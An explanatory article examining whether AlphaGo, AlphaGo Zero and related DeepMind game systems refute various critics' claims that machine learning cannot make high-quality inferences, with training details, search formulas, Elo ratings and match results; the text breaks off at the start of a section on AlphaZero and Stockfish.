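# AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the claim that machine learning cannot make high-quality inferences

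## The claim about machine learning and what would count against it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Most of its best-known systems since 2012 use neural networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning. Critics have long held that such systems only match patterns, and that their conclusions cannot be as good as those of human experts or of methods that experts design. Defenders usually cite two systems from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo beat professional players at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These systems are evidence against some forms of the criticism but not others, because the critics did not all make the same claim.

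### Inference and its quality

To infer is to draw a conclusion about something unknown from the evidence at hand. A doctor who diagnoses malaria from a fever makes an inference, and so does a Go player who judges that White is ahead in a half-finished game. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, whatever it produces, so a chatbot writing a birthday poem performs inference in their sense. The dispute concerns only the first sense.

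Inference quality is how close a conclusion comes to the truth, or to the best available choice, given the evidence, regardless of how the conclusion was reached. Many critics also care about how a conclusion was reached, and it is easy to confuse that with its quality. One example is the computer scientist Erik Larson, who described his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in a Mind Matters interview (2021) as an exposition of deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction draws out what must be true if the premises are true, induction moves from many observed cases to a general rule, and abduction guesses at an explanation for something observed. Larson's book argues that AI works by induction, while people make conjectures informed by context, which nobody knows how to program.

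Larson extends this to Bayesian networks, a technique that Judea Pearl devised in the 1980s for computing how probable each possible cause is, given a set of observations. In an interview for TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson called them variants of induction. Yet a Bayesian network can identify malaria as the most likely cause of fever and body aches in a traveller back from Africa, an example from Quanta Magazine's interview with Pearl, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Larson may be right that the network performs no abduction, but its diagnosis can still be correct, and the quality of the inference depends on the diagnosis.

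### Neural networks, training and unseen cases

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the colour of the stone on each point of a Go board. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. There may be a few layers or several dozen, and the last one gives the output, which may be a label, a probability or a move.

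Training sets the network's weights, which start out random and so give random answers. A training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error L, and calculates how L would change if each weight w grew slightly (this is called backpropagation). It replaces w by w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, so that each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. The known answers can come from people, as when a network learns to predict the moves of expert players, which is called imitation learning. They can also come from the results of games the program plays, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

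A low error on the training examples proves little, since a network with millions of weights can store the answers without finding any rule behind them. Researchers therefore test on cases held back from training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on a later version of AlphaGo, lists the errors of an older network that predicted the winners of Go games: 0.19 on the games in its training set and 0.37 on games outside it. The researchers also trained a newer network to predict the moves of amateur players. It picked the move that the human had played in 62.0% of training positions and 60.4% of unseen ones, so little of its accuracy came from memorization. On games between professionals its accuracy fell to 54.3%. Professionals may simply be harder to predict, but new examples of a familiar kind are also an easier test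 than examples of a different kind.

### Four versions of the claim

The human-ceiling claim is that a system which learns from human examples cannot do better than the humans it learned from. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on human feedback, states that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, since it copies the expert's errors too. AlphaGo's developers were more cautious, and Silver and colleagues wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling". Eight years later, David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They add a second ceiling, which arises when human raters score a system's actions before anyone has seen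 the consequences. The system then cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. Both ceilings apply to learning from human data and judgement, and the remedy Silver and Sutton propose, learning from experience, is also machine learning.

Taken strictly, the claim fails even for imitation. Suppose three players each find the best move 70% of the time and err independently. A network that copies the move most of them prefer will find it at least 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) refines this idea with a model that estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each kind of situation and learns mainly from the skilled ones. The resulting player could outperform even the best demonstrator, and the tests included chess and robot control. According to the 2018 research plan,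 an imitator can also beat people by acting faster and more consistently. These examples are still compatible with a looser limit, somewhat above the individual teacher. The evidence that a system can go far beyond that limit has to come from elsewhere.

The hand-design claim is that on hard problems, learned methods do worse than methods that experts have built their knowledge into. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes a version of this claim about cause and effect. He lists seven tasks that he thinks machine learning at the time could not do and that causal modelling had already accomplished. In causal modelling, a person draws a graph of what affects what, and a program then works out from the graph whether the data can answer a given question and, if so, by what formula. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Pearl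 expected people to program the first such models, in perhaps ten years, and machines to propose their own later.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, makes a milder complaint. He writes that researchers deliberately keep prior knowledge out of their systems even when it is well established. One network, for example, learned from raw pixels to predict whether towers of blocks would fall, without Newton's laws built in. Marcus concludes that deep learning needs other tools beside it, not that they outperform it. Sutton took the opposite side in a 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, researchers keep forcing their own intuitions into algorithms, but methods with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge eventually win.

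Marcus is the main proponent of the pattern-only claim, that neural networks recognise familiar patterns but cannot work out consequences in new cases. His simplest illustration is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The numbers were written in binary, and all the training numbers were even. The networks returned even numbers correctly, including some they had not been trained on, but when given 15 they returned 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, and the networks had learned to end every answer that way. Marcus calls the region around the training examples the "training space" and holds that networks can fill in gaps inside it but cannot go beyond it. The 1997 networks had only three layers, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about later ones. He therefore adds newer cases, including a system trained on the video game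 Breakout that failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, draw a similar line between pattern recognition, which aims at prediction, and model-building, which aims at understanding why things happen and what else could have happened. But they state that their paper, which is about AI that tries to resemble human thought, has little bearing on other AI. They also expect that future neural networks may acquire the abilities the paper finds missing. The popular version of the argument leaves out both points and claims that a network "just" matches patterns and so must do badly.

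The no-explanation claim is that machine learning predicts but does not find causes or explanations. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) illustrate it for newspaper readers by saying that a learning program cannot tell whether a rooster's crowing makes the sun rise or the other way round. Pearl's argument for the claim sorts questions into three levels. The first is association, or how probable Y is given that one has observed X, written P(y|x). For example, a shop can see from its records that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss. The second is intervention, or how probable Y would be if one made X happen, written P(y|do(x)), as when the shop wonders what doubling a price would do. The third and highest level is counterfactual, such as whether a patient's headache would have gone without the aspirin. Pearl's rule is that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher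 one.

More observational data alone can't settle how changing X affects Y. Suppose a third quantity, Z, is connected with both. If Z influences X and Y, the effect of making X happen is P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z)P(z). If X influences Z, which in turn influences Y, the effect is P(y|x). The two formulas usually give different numbers, but the same table of observations is compatible with both cases. To choose between them, someone has to know whether Z influences X or X influences Z, or else change X and see what happens to Y.

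In 2018 Pearl said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". His complaint concerns the kind of question such systems can answer, though readers often take it as a verdict that deep learning performs badly. When the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed, Pearl answered that he was very impressed, since nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

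Some philosophers of science reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes several, including Srećković, Berber and Filipović, who contend that machine-learning models make predictions without the theory needed to interpret the correlations causally. Andrews replies that every scientific use of machine learning involves theory, because people rely on it when they pose the problem, choose the data, design the model and judge the results. This reply removes one reason for denying that machine learning can explain, but it does not show that any particular model does.

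### What one counterexample can refute

The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on whether it is universal or a generalisation, a distinction Marcus mentions in passing. "All men are mortal" covers every case, so one immortal man would refute it, whereas "dogs have four legs" is a generalisation that allows for a three-legged dog. If the claim is that no learned system can make high-quality inferences, one sound counterexample from any field, however narrow, is enough to refute it. If the claim is that learned systems usually do worse than experts, a single success counts for very little, and only a survey across many problems could settle it. Refuting a claim about open-ended problems requires a counterexample from an open-ended problem.

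The critics mostly make the more careful kinds of claim. Marcus uses "thus far" in the headings of nearly all his ten concerns. He names Go as an example of the stable world, with unvarying rules, in which deep learning should work best. His doubts centre on questions such as how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle, and a victory at Go does not answer them. A review from the Independent Institute reduces Larson's argument to three steps: human-level intelligence requires abduction, no one knows how to program abduction, and so computers do not have human-level intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes extremely well contradicts none of these steps.

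Pearl's rule about levels is a mathematical result, so no experiment will overturn it. The only open question is whether a given system learned from passive observations alone. A program that tries moves and sees what follows does not, and Pearl himself notes that AI planners gain knowledge of interventions by carrying out actions. His statements about what no learning machine "in operation today" could do describe 2018, so later systems can make them out of date without making them false.

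Even the sweeping form of the claim takes a sound counterexample to refute, and the first thing to check is whether the comparison was fair. Both sides should work from the same evidence, with resources that are comparable or at least stated. Equal thinking time is not enough, because hardware can differ. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, every program had five seconds a move, but the newest ran on 4 specialised chips and an older one on 48. The test cases must also lie outside the training data, and preferably not be near-copies of anything in it.

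To count against the claim, a result also has to come from the learned part of the system. This can be hard to establish, because Go programs combine a network with a search procedure that programmers wrote, and AlphaFold, as Larson describes it in *AI in Biology*, builds in physical constraints on how proteins fold. If the hand-written part produced the success, the result would favour the hand-design claim. Researchers can separate the two by running the learned part alone, as Silver and colleagues did when they entered their network as a player without its search. Marcus took up the question of which part was responsible in a later paper on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

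### Measuring quality with and without the truth

Predicted protein shapes can usually be checked against shapes that laboratories have determined by experiment. A score called GDT, from 0 to 100, measures how much of a predicted shape lies close to the experimental one. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, groups submit predictions for structures that are not yet public, which meets the requirement for unseen cases. This method works only where an experimental answer exists. Larson points out that the main laboratory techniques suit proteins that fold into one stable shape, so a test based on their results is less informative about proteins that keep changing shape.

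Go offers no such answer sheet. For most positions on the full-size board nobody knows the best move. Counting how often a program agrees with expert players would be easy, but it would mark down every improvement on the experts. Researchers therefore let players meet and infer their strength from the results, usually on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

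E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a gap of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 76%. (Silver and colleagues round this to 75%.) Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives about 91%.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by a chain of games. Programs that play mostly against related programs can get inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's ratings were unrealistically high for this reason, so they added the results of its matches against human professionals to tie the scale to human play. Even a well-anchored rating measures a player against other players, not against perfect play. It depends on the positions that arose in games against those opponents, so it would not reflect a weakness that none of them knew how to exploit.

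## 2015 to 2016: AlphaGo beats professional Go players

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Until October 2015, no program had beaten a professional on the full-size board without a handicap (free moves at the start for the weaker player). In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched huge numbers of positions and scored them with an evaluation function, a formula its programmers had written to judge which side had the better position.

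Chess programs look some moves ahead and use the evaluation function to judge the positions they reach, rather than searching to the end of the game. Both steps were much harder in Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80, which gives 35^80 ≈ 10^123 possible sequences. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 per game, or 250^150 ≈ 10^360 sequences. No one could write a good evaluation function for Go either. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that many researchers thought it impossible to represent or learn one, partly because small tactical details can reverse who is winning. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer explains that a small amount of knowledge is enough for a strong chess program but not for a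 strong Go program. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, called the machinery of computer chess "pretty useless" for Go, in a magazine report that the American Go Association summarised in 2014.

Programmers got round the problem with Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by counting the wins in many rollouts, quick games played to the end with partly random moves. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, combined rollouts with a search tree. The tree grows from the current position to the positions that can follow it, and the program sends most of its rollouts through the moves that have done best so far. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* treats this method, Monte Carlo tree search, as the dividing point in the history of Go programs. It needed a great deal of computing, about 360 million random games during one game against a professional. Even then, Crazy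 Stone needed a four-stone handicap to compete with a 65-year-old professional.

Go players hold ranks called dan, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals. By 2015 the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan amateur on KGS, an online Go server. Many experts expected programs to need at least another ten years to beat a professional.

According to Maddison and colleagues, most of the recent gains had come from giving the search more and better knowledge of Go, and programmers widely saw knowledge as the bottleneck. That view is close to the hand-design claim, although some of the knowledge already came from data. Crazy Stone, for example, weighted a large collection of common stone patterns from expert games and could predict an expert's next move 35% of the time. In December 2014, two groups did much better with deep neural networks. Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep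 Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* reached 44.4%, and Maddison and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, reached 55%. Maddison and colleagues also found that deeper networks played much better. Among their networks of equal width, one with 3 layers won 62% of its games against GnuGo, an older program without Monte Carlo search, and one with 12 layers won 97%.

The network could predict expert moves without playing at an expert's level, however. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6-dan amateur, guessed the expert's move in 52% of positions, about as often as the network. Yet when the network played without any search, it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program of about 2-dan strength, running 100,000 rollouts a move. The researchers had included the rank of the player behind each move in the training data, so they could set the network to play like a 1-dan or a 9-dan.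 Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when imitating a 1-dan and 68% when imitating a 9-dan.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo combines networks of this kind with Monte Carlo tree search. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes its parts as fairly standard, and most of them are familiar to students in a Cornell course on reinforcement learning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain how DeepMind trained the networks in three stages and then used them in a search during play.

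The first stage produced a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. The network has 13 layers and takes in 48 numbers for each point of the board. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan there, raising the probability of the move that the human had chosen. On positions held back from training, the best version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time. Silver and colleagues compare this with 44.4%, the best result from other research groups, but the improvement on DeepMind's own 2014 network was only about two percentage points. The team also trained a cruder policy for rollouts, a weighted sum of small stone patterns. It predicts only 24.2% of human moves, but it picks a move in 2 microseconds, whereas the network takes 3 milliseconds.

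In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. (With a single opponent, it might have learned only how to beat that one.) After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. For a move a in position s, the change in the weights ρ is proportional to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ,

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave the move, and z is +1 if the player who made it won and −1 if that player lost. Bad moves in won games get a push in the wrong direction, but over many games such errors tend to cancel. Agreement with humans no longer counts for anything at this stage. The team ran about 1.3 million games of this kind in one day on 50 graphics processors.

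A policy network ranks moves but doesn't estimate who is ahead, so the team also trained a value network. The first one, trained on the human games, memorised them, and its error nearly doubled to 0.37 on unseen positions. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network can learn to recognise the game and recall its winner. The team therefore generated more than 30 million separate games and took one position from each. The imitation network played the first part of each game, the program then made one random move for variety, and the self-play network finished the game. A value network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on unseen positions. Because the two value networks learned from different games, this small gap is better evidence of reduced memorisation than the fall from 0.37. The second network learned to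 predict who wins when the self-play network plays both sides, which the team used as a substitute for the unknown result of perfect play.

AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move. Each one starts at the current position and follows the tree of moves examined so far, taking the move with the highest Q + u at every step. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The bonus first directs the search to moves that a strong human would consider, then shrinks as visits add up, so Q has more influence on the choice. At the end of the path, the value network gives an estimate v between −1 and +1, and a rollout gives a result z of −1 or +1. The program combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = 0.5, and includes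 V in the average of every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the most visited move, because a few lucky results can distort an average more easily than a count.

Suppose there are two moves, A and B, and the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N). The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.1. The search has tried A five times, with an average result of 0.10, and has never tried B, so B's Q is 0.

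- For A, Q + u = 0.10 + 0.6/6 = 0.20.
- For B, Q + u = 0 + 0.1/1 = 0.10.

The search tries A again and finds a strong reply. The value network gives −0.6 and the rollout ends in a loss, so V = 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.8. A's average drops to (5 × 0.10 − 0.8)/6 = −0.05 and its bonus to 0.6/7 ≈ 0.09, for a total of about 0.04. B is now ahead, still at 0.10, so the search tries it. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout wins, then V = 0.6, and B's total becomes 0.6 + 0.1/2 = 0.65. The next simulations go to B unless its results get worse. The actual formula also multiplies the bonus by 5 and by the square root of the number of simulations that have passed through the position, so the bonus of a move that isn't being tried grows slowly and the search eventually returns to it.

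AlphaGo played better when P came from the network that imitated humans, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it was based on self-play. In its match against a human champion, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

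### Tests of the learned parts

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo's neural networks without search. The self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations a move, compared with 11% for the 2014 network. Self-play did not produce all of that improvement, since the 2016 imitation network, also without search, won about 55% against Pachi at 400,000 simulations a move. A direct match between the two 2016 networks isolates the effect of self-play better, and the self-play network won more than 80% of those games.

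The value network predicted the winner from positions in expert games more accurately than the fast rollouts did. A single evaluation came close to the accuracy of rollouts by the self-play network, using 15,000 times less computation.

Finally, the team removed parts of AlphaGo and entered the reduced versions in a tournament at five seconds a move. In versions without the policy network, a simpler policy based on stone patterns replaced it. The team anchored the Elo scale to a professional player's rating of 2908.

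| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |
| Pachi | 1298 |

The search with rollouts but no deep network was rated more than 400 points below Crazy Stone. Adding the two networks raised its rating by over 1,400 points. The full version, which combines the value network with rollouts, won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. The imitation network without search was far weaker than the full system and won only about 8% of its games against Crazy Stone.

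AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. AlphaGo had more hardware, with 48 processors and 8 graphics processors, compared with 32 processors for Crazy Stone and 8 for Zen. But hardware does not explain the whole margin, because AlphaGo rated 2181 with one graphics processor and two seconds a move, about 250 points above Crazy Stone at five seconds a move.

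Speed also affected which policy network AlphaGo used. The network that predicted 57.0% of human moves averaged its answers over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against the network AlphaGo used, which predicted 55.4%. With search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

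In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion of the previous three years, to play AlphaGo in London. The games were private, with a referee. A version of AlphaGo running on many machines won the five formal games 5–0. AlphaGo also won five faster informal games 3–2, for a combined record of 8–2. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits and had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. In one of the informal games, he answered a move differently from the reply AlphaGo's search had predicted, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted reply.

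DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, together with a match in March against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles. Schaeffer and David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, told Scientific American that they expected Lee to win. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running record by DeepMind's chief executive, reports that AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth, which stayed close until the end. Each side had two hours a game plus overtime.

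The 4–1 score is strong evidence that AlphaGo was at Lee's level and weaker evidence that it was better than him. A program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four of five games against him about 19% of the time (6/32). AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui were more lopsided, but he was a weaker player than Lee.

The second game became famous for AlphaGo's 37th move, a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine based on probability calculation, but that this move had changed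 his mind and the program was surely creative.

Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance that a human would have played move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to Google Arts & Culture, the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It most likely came from the policy network, the part trained to predict human moves, and is not based on a count of professionals' choices in that position. Fan Hui, who later studied the match data at DeepMind and is quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026), says AlphaGo had predicted a different move a few moves earlier and found move 37 only after Lee played move 36. This fits AlphaGo's search rule, which gives an improbable move only a small bonus, so the search explores it little until that move's results are good or other moves do badly.

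An unusual move is not necessarily a good one. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, so the figure means that humans would rarely choose such a move, not that they couldn't. Better evidence for the quality of move 37 is that AlphaGo won the game, although one win cannot settle the value of a single move among more than a hundred. Professionals who analysed the move also admired it, and Silver says such shoulder hits are now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

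Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, but then Lee played move 78, which the American commentator Michael Redmond called brilliant, and AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79. It resigned after 180 moves, as it does when its estimated chance of winning falls below about 10%. DeepMind's record of the match gives no technical cause for the mistake. One plausible explanation is that the search had spent little effort on move 78 because the policy network gave it such a low probability. If so, imitating humans made the search efficient but also led it to neglect this move. Researchers later found much more reliable ways to beat programs of this type.

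### The human-ceiling and hand-design claims after AlphaGo

AlphaGo was first trained to imitate players on the KGS Go server, few if any of whom could have beaten Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Learning from human examples therefore did not limit the whole system to the level of the players it learned from. It improved beyond imitation because the team added games the program played against itself, a value network trained on those games, and search. The imitation network alone was weaker than the players it copied, and lost most of its games to Crazy Stone, a 6-dan program. AlphaGo is therefore not evidence against a limit on pure imitation, but it does refute the wider claim that a system trained on human games must stay below the best humans.

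Professional players have also learned from these programs, which would be hard to explain if the programs only repeated human play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of their decisions rose significantly after AlphaGo's victory. The study measured quality with a superhuman Go program, so players who simply memorised the moves such programs choose would also have scored better. Dharna and colleagues conclude more broadly from move 37 and similar cases that systems trained on rewards can create new knowledge as well as fill in gaps between their examples. AlphaGo found move 37 partly through search, because its network trained to imitate humans gave the move a very low probability.

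Deep Blue's programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. Nobody had managed to write a good one for Go, and AlphaGo learned its evaluation from the results of games. It then clearly outperformed programs that experts had spent years designing by hand, so the hand-design claim fails as a rule about all hard problems.

But AlphaGo was only partly learned. People programmed its search, the rules of Go and the patterns used in rollouts, and they designed the input to its networks. This input had 48 numbers for each point on the board. Besides the colours of the stones, they included how long ago a stone was played there, how many empty points adjoined its group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a long forced chase) would work. Silver and colleagues tested the value of these inputs by training policy networks on fewer of them. When used in AlphaGo's search, a network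 that received only the stone colours and a constant won 15% of its games against the version with all 48 inputs, a gap of about 300 Elo points. Adding the recent history of moves raised this to 34%, a gap of about 115 points. Human knowledge of Go therefore made a measurable difference, though a much smaller one than the two networks made together.

AlphaGo's results do not show whether a program could have reached this level without the 160,000 human games. DeepMind tested that in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and took only the positions of the stones as input.

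## 2017 to 2020: Game systems that learn without human games

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero replaces AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single neural network. The network receives the current board position, the seven before it, and the colour to play. It needs the earlier positions because Go forbids some moves that repeat a position, and the current board doesn't show which moves those are. The network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate between −1 and +1 of how the game will end for the player to move.

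The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaGo's but without rollouts, so v is its only estimate of how good a new position is. During training it runs 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds, and turns the visit counts into a second set of probabilities, π. A move that received 800 of the 1,600 visits gets 0.5. The search has examined what can follow each move, so π usually favours much stronger moves than p does. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues turn this difference into a training loop that starts from random weights:

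1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search before every move. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gives variety, and after that it plays the most visited move.
2. For each position, the program stores π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
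3. The training program draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v towards z.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn produces better training targets for the network. At the start, the network's outputs are useless, and the only information about good play comes from the rules, which determine who won each finished game.

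The error that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the network's weights. The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second, short for a sum over all moves, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. The third adds up the squares of the weights and multiplies the sum by c = 0.0001, which penalises large weights and so discourages the network from memorising individual games.

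Suppose the search divided its visits among three moves as π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), while the network had given p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.2, and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.14. It is smallest, about 0.80, when p equals π, so training raises the probability of the second move and lowers the other two. Each position therefore has its own target, whereas AlphaGo's self-play stage reinforced all of the winner's moves equally, including the bad ones.

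### Results against earlier versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours the team matched the two under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 while using far fewer tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks).

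The 100–0 score reflects more than self-play, because the network's design had also changed. To isolate the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. A newer kind of layer, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's strength, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. A good part of the winning margin therefore probably came from the better network design.

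AlphaGo Master is a better opponent for judging the value of human games, because it had the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human players. It also kept AlphaGo's hand-written inputs and rollouts. In January 2017, Master won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Their ratings, 5,185 for Zero and 4,858 for Master, predict that Zero would score about 87%, close to the actual result.

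Master had three kinds of human help, and its match against AlphaGo Zero does not separate their effects. The result shows that a program could do without all three, and perhaps that some of them did harm. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the new method's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Master had started from human games and still beat every professional it met, so any limit those games imposed was well above human level. Master is therefore the more direct counterexample to the human-ceiling claim, since AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games.

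AlphaGo Zero is more relevant to the hand-design claim. Its developers listed the knowledge of Go built into it: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. None of this is advice on how to play well. Earlier programs had at least a rule against filling in one's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), but AlphaGo Zero had to learn this by itself.

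### Predicting experts and playing better than they do

Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate players on KGS, so the two differ mainly in their training. The human-trained network picked the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network and 51.3% for a larger self-taught network after 40 days of training. But when both kinds of network used the same search, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

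In the 2017 comparison, the network that predicted expert moves better was the weaker player. The stronger network matched experts less often because, at least some of the time, it had found a better move. Judging inference quality by agreement with professionals would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. DeepMind's 2014 network had already shown that a program can predict expert moves as often as a strong amateur does and still play badly.

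The networks also predicted who would win the professional games, but the paper is inconsistent about which network did better. Its main text says the network trained on human games made the better predictions, yet the listed errors are 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-taught one, where lower is better. If these figures are right, the self-taught network predicted the winners more accurately without having learned from any human games.

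The comparison is a limited test of human data in general. The KGS games were played by amateurs, and each position was labelled only with the move the player chose, whereas a search gives a probability for every move. When training on human games, the team also reduced the weight of the winner-prediction error to a hundredth to stop the network from memorising results. A larger set of professional games with better labels might have produced a stronger imitator, but that imitator still could not have discovered that a move all professionals favour is a mistake.

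AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and over the full three days of training it found five joseki (standard corner sequences) that are common in professional games. It later replaced some of them with variations that professionals had not known.

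Ladders are among the first things that people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. One possible reason is that each layer of its network combines information only from neighbouring points, while a ladder can cross the whole board, so a stone in the far corner can decide whether it works. The original AlphaGo did not have this difficulty because its programmers supplied the outcome of ladders as an input. A person can follow a ladder by applying one simple rule repeatedly, and under the pattern-only claim networks cannot take this kind of step. AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn to play ladders, but its slowness suggests that it did not do so by learning the rule.

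### AlphaZero and the dispute over Stockfish

Go had never had a strong hand-written evaluation function, so beating the older Go programs was a limited test of the hand-design claim. Chess was a harder test because programmers and strong players had refined its programs for decades. These programs combined an evaluation function with a search, a design that Alan Turing proposed in 1952, according to *Learning to Play*. Their search, called alpha-beta, skips only the lines of play it can prove irrelevant because a player already has a better option elsewhere.

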